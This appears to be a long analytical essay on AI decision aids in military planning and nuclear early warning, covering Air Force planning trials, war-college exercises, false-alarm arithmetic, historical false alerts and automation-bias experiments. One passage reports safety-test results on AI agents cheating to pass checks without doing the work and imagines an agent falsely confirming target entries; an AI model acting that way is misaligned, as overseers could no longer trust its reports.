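American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to push forward, so they measured progress by counting enemy dead. They reasoned that if US and South Vietnamese forces could kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, North Vietnam would have to give up. The real objective was a South Vietnamese government that could survive, but nobody had a good way to measure that, and raising the body count gradually became the goal instead.

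The body count then began to change how units behaved. Officers' careers could depend on it, so some inflated their numbers or reported dead civilians as fighters. In Operation Speedy Express, which lasted from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, or about one for every fifteen bodies. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Meanwhile, the communist forces often chose when to fight and when to withdraw, which let them limit their losses. The United States reported favourable kill ratios for years but still failed to achieve its objective.

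A better computer would not have helped, because a modern optimiser given the same reports and the same score would have found more operations like Speedy Express, and faster. Judging progress by the number of targets struck per day could do similar damage now, because strikes are easy to count and a system like Maven can increase them without bringing a war closer to its end.

### The Air Force trials

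Machines have beaten human staffs at some military planning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments known as DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and an in-house team built planning tools, and the Air Force compared them with officers working by hand. The first experiment made planning about seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The next two had these results:

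| | Task | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Choose weapons for identified targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Plan sequences of actions, such as a bomber's approach with refuelling and support | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options viable | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's options viable |

Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how good the AI tools' output was. Henley says in the Air Force's own release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, that the tools were as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme behind the trials, told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and described subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, since people make unworkable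 plans too, and the teams had only two weeks to build their software.

DASH 3 produced the stronger result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's release on that trial, reports that the tools took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. But the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general, and the release gives no scores for the other tools. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. The trial therefore cannot show whether the developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described.

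These reservations probably do not account for a gap of 49 percentage points. A staff that insisted on doing this work by hand would be committing disuse, since a machine does it twice as well in a twentieth of the time. The task meets most of the five conditions: the objective is clear, the simulation has no real enemy feeding it false information, and people can check fuel and timing before anyone takes off. The trials did not test whether a viable strike would make the enemy surrender or escalate.

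A tool can also produce more solutions than a staff can check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem. Henley mentions one case in which 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be invalid. The staff would have to automate the checking too, which is feasible for fuel and range but not for the enemy's reaction.

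The Air Force held a follow-up trial in May 2026. In July, while the Air Force was still analysing the data, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported that early trends again showed faster decisions.

### The Army War College exercises

Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 had less encouraging results. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how officers used Donovan, a staff tool from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

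In a war game about the Pacific, the instructors at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked it for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf describe this as anchoring, in which people stick to an early suggestion after they have reason to abandon it.

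People could have checked for the flaw in this plan. The team could have compared the plan with its list of available forces at the start, and a program could have done so automatically. A task can therefore meet the first condition and still go wrong if the staff have no routine that makes them check.

In the other exercise, students on a course for Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason abductively, meaning that they cannot draw inferences about a problem without precedent. They attribute this to how the models learn from existing text.

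The exercise does not support a conclusion that broad. The scenario never mentioned Taiwan, and the students also missed it. The facilitator had noticed the same omission in other students' proposals after Taiwan dropped out of the news. No comparison group worked without the tool, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise is better evidence that a staff should not assume a model's output covers everything relevant.

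### One tool for every task

A 2025 CSET report on military decision aids groups their limits under scope, data and human-machine interaction. Its warnings about data largely match the conditions above: examples from war are scarce, commanders struggle to get accurate information even about their own forces, and enemies deceive. Scope and human-machine interaction concern how people use a machine.

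Scope is the range of tasks an aid is meant for. Probasco and colleagues, whose 2024 paper uses the same framework, describe early demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy". One assistant identifies enemy units, looks up facts about a country, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to a drone. The answers for these tasks in the table above would be very different, but the officer requests all of them through the same chat window. Unless someone has marked which tasks testers have covered, officers are likely to drift from tested tasks to untested ones.

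CSET warns that language models can state falsehoods confidently and make up reasons for their recommendations. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. The wording of a forecast matters too. A screen might show a 90% chance of an uprising, or show that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version gives an officer reason to ask how many cases there were and whether this country resembles them.

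### Does general ability settle the matter?

Any fixed list of tasks that machines cannot do faces a serious objection, and such lists have aged badly. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If a machine can find proofs that the best mathematicians failed to find for decades, it seems odd to doubt its advice on a naval blockade. National leaders also have no more data on nuclear war than the machine has.

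Mathematics, however, meets the conditions unusually well. A proof is right or wrong, and a program can check a formal proof line by line. A system can make thousands of failed attempts and discard them without harming anyone. A president cannot try one response to a crisis, see how it turns out, and then go back and try another. The proofs show that a machine can reason very well, but in a crisis nobody has a comparable way to tell good advice from bad advice that sounds good.

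Some uncertainty will remain however good the machine becomes. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to predicting what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. Even the world's best mathematician wins only a third of the time against someone who chooses at random. Real leaders are more predictable than that, so ability helps, but a machine cannot infer an intention for which there is no evidence.

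Greater ability is still a reason to expect fewer mistakes, even on untested tasks. Progress on ordinary work has been rapid but uneven. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best models can now do passable work on about a fifth of a set of freelance jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier. This average doesn't establish whether a model could do passable work on a particular crisis memo.

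Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people have the advantage over machines in strategy and command, but they offer more argument than measurement. Nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a president's judgment of how one would unfold is untested too. It would be unfair to reject a machine for lacking a record that no human adviser has. A better test would be to give the same exercises to staffs with and without the aid, and have judges compare their advice without knowing which staffs had used it. That could reveal overlooked options and factual errors, but it would not settle which choice was best.

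Until there are results of that kind, the conditions support limiting how much weight a machine's advice carries, but they do not prove that people choose better. Part of the case for leaving the choice to a leader is that a leader has the authority to put lives at risk and can be held to account for it. A leader can also use a machine's idea without trusting the machine. If a model predicts that a blockade would cut off an ally's fuel, the staff can check the ally's fuel supply.

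Looking things up matters more because AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker measures cheating as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that models often learn to cheat in training, where they earn rewards for passing checks and may find ways to pass without doing the work.

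Suppose a headquarters orders an agent to confirm that 1,000 entries in a target database match recent photographs. If agents cheated on each entry at the rates above, the best would falsely mark 8 entries as confirmed and the worst 628. An officer who checked a sample of entries against the photographs would soon discover the worst agent's cheating but could easily miss the best agent's 8 false confirmations. If the order were instead to assess a rival's intentions from all the available intelligence, the officer would have no photographs to check the answer against, and an agent that had skipped most of the reports might produce an answer as polished as one that had read them all.

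The rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Grok's rate on CheatBench was 78%. Neither test used military staff work, so a command would have to measure the rate on its own tasks, which it can do only when it can check the results.

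## What goes wrong when a machine is asked to warn of attack?

Nuclear attacks are so rare that false alarms will far outnumber true ones. The United States has run missile-warning radars since 1960, and every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. The task otherwise seems to suit a machine, because either someone has launched a missile or nobody has, and everyone will know which within about half an hour.

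### The arithmetic of rare events

The figures here are only an illustration, because nobody knows the true ones. Divide time into windows of one hour. Let the chance of an attack in any window be one in a million, which is nearly 1% a year. Let a sensor catch 99.9% of attacks and raise a false alarm in one window in a thousand, or about nine times a year. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

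chance of attack given an alarm = (d × a) ÷ (d × a + f × (1 − a))

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is da / (da + f(1 − a)), where a is the chance of attack before the alarm, d is the share of attacks the sensor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. If a is 0.000001, d is 0.999 and f is 0.001, the numerator is 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001. The denominator adds 0.001 × 0.999999 to this, for a total of about 0.001. The chance that the attack is real is therefore about 0.1%, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false.

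With a second sensor of the same quality, the probability that both detect a real attack is 0.999², or about 0.998. If their false alarms are fully independent, the probability that both go off by mistake is 0.001², or one in a million. An attack is about as rare, so when both sensors go off, the chance of an attack is about 50%.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms are shared-cause errors, produced by a fault in a computer that handles both. The shared fault produces a double false alarm in 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of windows. Unrelated coincidences add 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. Over a billion windows, with 1,000 attacks, the three cases look like this:

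| | Attacks that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 998 | About 1,000 | About 50% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 998 | About 100,800 | About 1% |

In the last row, the shared fault causes more than 99% of the double false alarms. Eliminating every other kind of false alarm would barely change the result.

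### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm with a 0.1% chance of being real may still justify doing something. Let p be the chance of attack, B the harm that acting prevents if the attack is real, and C the harm that acting causes if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If losing bombers on the ground would be 10,000 times worse than starting their engines needlessly, starting them is justified once the probability of attack exceeds about 0.01%, and one alarm is enough to pass that threshold. But if a mistaken missile launch would do ten times the harm that a justified one prevents, the threshold for launching is about 91%, and even two independent alarms fall well short. The threshold rises further if submarines could retaliate after an attack anyway, because an early launch then prevents less harm.

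*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes NORAD's three levels of emergency conference call. Duty officers held the first. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders, and the third, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America. Four reached the second level and none reached the third. Of those four, one followed a Soviet training launch, one followed a piece of rocket falling out of orbit, and two began inside NORAD's own computers.

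### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, days after the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, the moon rose and reflected the radar's signal. NORAD's display showed alarm level five, the highest at the time. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. The echo also took 20 minutes to pass from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, while a missile's flight lasts about 30 minutes. The history does not record how long the staff took to decide.

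*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues) gives much the same account. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats a more dramatic version, in which the radar indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty. Neither official account mentions that figure. If a computer did display it, the number may have described how closely the echo resembled a missile rather than the chance of an attack.

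Engineers programmed the system to discard echoes from the moon. Electrical noise from vehicles near the antennas then caused more false alarms, and later so did satellites and their debris. Each fix worked, but the engineers found each cause only after it had caused a false alarm.

### A test attack and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, someone at NORAD accidentally fed a test attack into the live warning computers. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The computers automatically passed the warning to other command posts, whose displays could not confirm the attack because they relied on the same source.

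Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the checks in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the warning false in under six minutes, but fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces, though Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe missile crews strapping themselves in and preparing to launch. The crews may have reacted to the warning without an order.

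Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had caught the error. NORAD then set up a separate $16 million test site to keep tests away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The next failure came from a routine check of the communication lines. NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip that cost 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Brown's memo of that June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the timing of the false alarm on June 3:

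- At the start, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles. The count soon jumped to 200.
- In less than two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.
- After six minutes, its display showed 2,020 missiles.
- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.
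- After 32 minutes, officers ended the threat assessment conference, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts had received different numbers. NORAD's own screen showed no attack, because its data travelled by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

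Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines a second time. A software change meant to catch a repeat did not work, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and added a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with data straight from the sensors before the bombers were alerted.

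Officers could tell the chip was faulty because its output made no sense. The test data of 1979 looked like a plausible attack, so they had to check the sensors rather than rely on the display. The sensors were useful in both years because their data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty part of the system.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war and called the bomber alerts prudent. They were less sure that staff could have handled a real attack during such confusion. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one, which would be disuse and could be as deadly as trusting a false alarm.

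### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles rising from the United States. The officer in charge of the warning bunker, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false in less than five minutes. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes him as saying, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov looked for visual confirmation before he reported his judgment to his superiors. By then, according to the Peace Magazine article, an automatic alert had already reached the general staff.

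Petrov also gave more specific reasons. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles did not fit. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that ground radars had detected nothing. This second reason is weaker than it sounds, because Soviet radars could detect American land-based missiles only about 13 minutes before impact, or some 17 minutes after launch. At the five-minute mark they would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. In a real attack, waiting for a second kind of sensor would use up some of the few minutes a leader has to decide.

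The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflecting off clouds. Soviet engineers knew about this danger and had placed their satellites to view American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space. Forden and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, partly because reflections were unlikely to fool the satellites in both orbits at once. Both groups detect infrared light, so their independence comes from their different viewing positions.

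Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. Podvig explains that Soviet leaders could respond to a warning with a preliminary command, which only made a launch possible. They would normally then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering the launch itself. Almost no documents on the incident are available, so much of the story depends on interviews and memoirs.

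People caught the error in all four cases, but four successes are weak evidence that they would catch the next one. By the formula for perfect records in the discussion of testing, a process that failed half the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row. The historical record is also biased toward successes, because few historians would have survived a failure to write about it.

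### The KGB's model of a surprise attack

A sensor can detect a launch only after it has happened. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried to get earlier warning from a computer model named RYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The main public source on RYAN is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified report to the US president by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

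The model compared the total strength of the two countries. Its database held about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. They included the state budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, received results monthly.

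American power always counted as 100, and the model rated Soviet power against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board reported a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within weeks. But it found no sign that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, and could not tell how much the results influenced Soviet leaders. Most of those leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a number from a computer appealed to them.

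The model's score measured Soviet weakness, so even a perfectly accurate score would not have been a warning of attack. KGB analysts treated weakness as danger because they assumed that the United States might strike once it was clearly superior. Data about Soviet currency reserves could not test that assumption, and the best historical evidence was against it, since the United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The score also never produced a dated forecast, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

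The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, under an operation with the same name. Its station in the United States had to set up a large unit to do this. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later described colleagues who sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. It isn't clear how much of the officers' reporting went into the computer, but reports like these could corrupt any such model. According to a CIA history (1997), the KGB dropped its usual caution in collecting this intelligence and relied heavily on East Germany's services.

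American agencies may have unintentionally made matters worse. The FBI told the Board that some double agents had given the Soviets material that could suggest preparations for a first strike. Several reports could therefore have seemed to confirm one another even though they all came from Moscow's own request or Washington's double agents. This would be a shared-cause error originating with people rather than a chip.

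American analysts disagreed about whether Moscow's fear was real. In a December 1983 assessment described by the National Security Archive, the CIA concluded that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war, and analysts reached a similar view in two 1984 estimates. The Board thought these judgments much too confident. It wanted analysts to state how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The rule for acting on an alarm uses the same two quantities, and the potential harm can justify caution even when the explanation is unlikely.

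### Predicting launches today

Current plans are less sweeping than RYAN, as far as public sources show. The contracts and commanders' statements mentioned earlier suggest that launch prediction has begun. Agahi writes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. The software is supposed to find connections that analysts would miss.

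A warning program could work much better than RYAN if it is limited to a narrow question. It might forecast missile tests from the trucks, radio traffic and road closures that tend to precede them. Each forecast would name a place and a date, and a satellite would soon show whether it was right. Over several years, testers could measure the program's accuracy.

A country may move missiles to prepare an attack, but it also moves them for exercises, maintenance and tests, or because it is afraid. These movements may look identical from above, and a warning program would have no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from. It could therefore have an excellent record of forecasting missile launches, such as tests, but no record of forecasting nuclear attacks.

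An untested forecast could do damage by making an alarm more convincing. Suppose a prediction program persuades leaders that the chance of attack in the next hour is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. After the first sensor alarm, they would then put the chance of attack at 50% instead of 0.1%. A bad forecast would have had the same effect as an alarm from a second, independent sensor, without detecting anything. If the program also used data from the satellite that later raised the alarm, a single fault could produce both the forecast and its apparent confirmation.

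Leaders should still take account of tension, because attacks probably are more likely in a crisis, but it is hard to estimate how much more likely. A leader who trusted RYAN in September 1983 would have had more reason to believe the report of five missiles as well.

### Could machine learning cut false alarms?

The case for machine learning is stronger for interpreting signals that sensors have already received. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to help rule out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

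If such a filter reduced false alarms a hundredfold and still caught 99.9% of attacks, the chance that an alarm in the example was real would rise from 0.1% to 9%. Officers would get about one false alarm every eleven years instead of nine a year, so they would give each alarm more attention but would have less practice. But a filter can also remove true alarms. If it caught only 95% of attacks, the chance that an alarm was real would still be about 9%, but the filter would be fifty times as likely to miss an attack, and a tester who looked only at false alarms would not notice.

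The historical cases suggest where a filter would help. It would probably help with sunlight on clouds, because satellites record it constantly and developers would have plenty of examples. It would have been less likely to help with the moonrise of 1960, since nobody had seen one on that radar before, though a program that detected unfamiliar signals might have flagged it.

A filter might have made the 1979 alarm worse. Developers have no real attacks to train their software on, so they have to use simulated ones, and the data on NORAD's screens that morning came from a simulated attack. A well-trained filter would probably have classified the data as an attack with high confidence. In 1980 a filter on the sensors would have made no difference, because the chip corrupted the messages after the sensor data had been processed. A simple rule comparing outgoing messages with the sensor data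 would have caught the fault without any machine learning.

Better classification also cannot separate objects that look alike to the sensor. On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket, launched to study the northern lights, rising off the coast of Norway. Forden and colleagues show that its speed, altitude and discarded parts closely matched those of an American Trident missile. Its path could also have suited a nuclear explosion meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Software that relied on speed, shape and altitude might well have classified it as the radar crews did. Russian leaders were probably reassured by a separate source, their satellites, which showed no launches from American missile fields. They reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

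### Testing without an attack

Testers can measure a warning aid's false-alarm rate without an attack. They could run it silently beside the existing system for several years and count every alarm that proved false. To show with 95% confidence that it gives a false alarm in fewer than one window in a million, they would need about three million windows without a false alarm. That takes 342 years with one-hour windows and under six years with one-minute windows. But the one-minute windows make the aid look better tested than it is, because the same clouds may be overhead for hundreds of minutes in a row, so those minutes aren't independent tests.

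Counting the false alarms that two sensors raise together would be even more useful. In the opening example, independent sensors would produce a double false alarm about once every 114 years. If they shared a tenth of their false alarms, they would produce one nearly every year. Two or three double false alarms in a few years would be strong evidence of a shared cause, and testers would have that evidence well before they could measure either sensor's own rate precisely.

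Detection is harder to test, but real launches give some evidence. Wainstein and colleagues report that an experimental American radio system detected 198 of 210 Soviet long-range missile tests in 1966 and 1967, or 94%. Satellites have also observed missiles in regional wars. These launches came singly or in small groups, so they do not show how well an aid would work against hundreds of missiles at once, let alone against an enemy trying to deceive it.

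Testers have only simulations of a large attack. Different people should write the training attacks and the test attacks, or a high score may show only that the software has learned one team's habits. Testers should also deliberately cause faults in a copy of the system that is isolated from the live one. They could leave test data in a feed, corrupt a message, or cut off a satellite, then see whether the aid reports a fault or an attack. They should include the alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 in every such test, although an aid that passes may simply have been trained on them.

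## Do officers trust machine advice too much or too little?

Officers sometimes trust machine advice too much and sometimes too little, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which is more common. Even when testers have measured an aid's errors well, officers must still decide how much weight to give its output. Most research on how they decide uses short tactical exercises, such as telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

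### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults from the general public, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants practised identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. They had five rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
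2. They then had ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.
3. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.
4. They kept their answer or changed it.

Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether each recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

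Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI using quiz questions and measures of familiarity and experience. They estimate that, when an AI advised them, people with no background changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

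The rise has better support than the fall. Only 25 participants got full marks on both quiz questions. The published coefficients also imply that the 16% figure is the model's estimate for a background score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest actual score was 0.86, for which the estimate is about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background.

About half of the recommendations were right, so changing an answer to follow one doesn't by itself show too much trust. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence. When those with little AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, they improved it only about half the time. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of such changes were improvements.

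### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The percentages need care, because they are shares of different things:

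| | Cadets | Civilians | Share of which rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 times) | 9.0% (143 times) | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 44.4% (229 times) | 45.1% (718 times) | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

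The paper's text also gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, about half the rates in its summary tables. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The first row above uses the summary tables because they give the number of rounds covered (2,072 for cadets and 6,254 for civilians).

In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves. The civilians had AI advice in about 45% of their 7,020 rounds, and half of all rounds were easier, so they had advice in about 1,580 easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues calculate the 9.0% from 1,592 rounds, so they almost certainly included rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates are more useful because they cover only rounds with wrong advice and account for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to AI.

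Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but their own counts cast doubt on this. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them, or 258. If cadets rejected it 229 times, they rejected it 89% of the time. But they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help, so in most of those 229 rounds they had probably already given the right answer and could not switch to it when the aid agreed with them. The experiment therefore gives no usable rate for rejecting correct advice.

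The cadets do seem to have handled wrong advice better than the civilians, but the cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and military decisions helped, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They found no significant link between a participant's background in AI and following wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the main cause. The cadets may have been better at the task, since the civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. However, the cadets' advantage with wrong advice persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

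The cadets also paid more attention to how the survey described the adviser. By the lower rates in the paper's text, they changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, so it was no guide to accuracy. An officer could make the same mistake by relying on an aid that testers had approved for a different task.

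### Israeli personnel and a targeting aid

The largest experiments on military personnel suggest that they trust machine advice too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

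The law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. This gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

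Approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them than when human analysts do is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable as the analysts. Comparing approval rates also does not show whether participants trusted both sources too much. An officer who approved 90% of the analysts' targets and 80% of the machine's would look averse to the machine, but if only 60% of the machine's targets were valid, the officer would still be approving too many of them.

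The results seem to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza that operators had only seconds to review suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli aid that helps identify suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how certain its commanders had decided an identification needed to be. If so, a sceptical operator would have had limited influence.

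Some personnel may give an aid no weight at all. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from an AI vision system, which correctly or incorrectly identified what the person was carrying. Neither kind of label made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

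The cadets knew the labels could be wrong, and they could look at the person themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Its result fits the idea that people rely on their own observations when they can, but a president who hears that missiles are on their way can see only what the warning system provides.

### War-college officers and strategic decisions

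For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The United States will draw its generals and admirals from this group. Officers rated their trust in each of nine invented AI systems on a five-point scale. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies the systems' features at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects trust.

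Civilian deaths mattered most. Compared with a system whose use killed no more than two civilians, one in the deadliest category lost about 1.2 points of trust. The effects of other features were smaller:

| Change in the AI system | Change in trust, in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| From moderate to maximum precision | Up about 0.4 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | Up about 0.4 |
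| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | Down about 0.4 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | Up about 0.2 |

Officers did not trust a system more when they learned that China or Russia had adopted it. This is a little reassuring, since fear of falling behind could have led them to trust an aid they knew little about.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions. But the survey asked officers to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt "a new AI-enabled military technology", which could be an airborne system for striking targets. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article on the survey, describes the results as evidence about trust in AI on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, but suggests that other researchers adapt the survey to cover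 decisions such as how to end a war.

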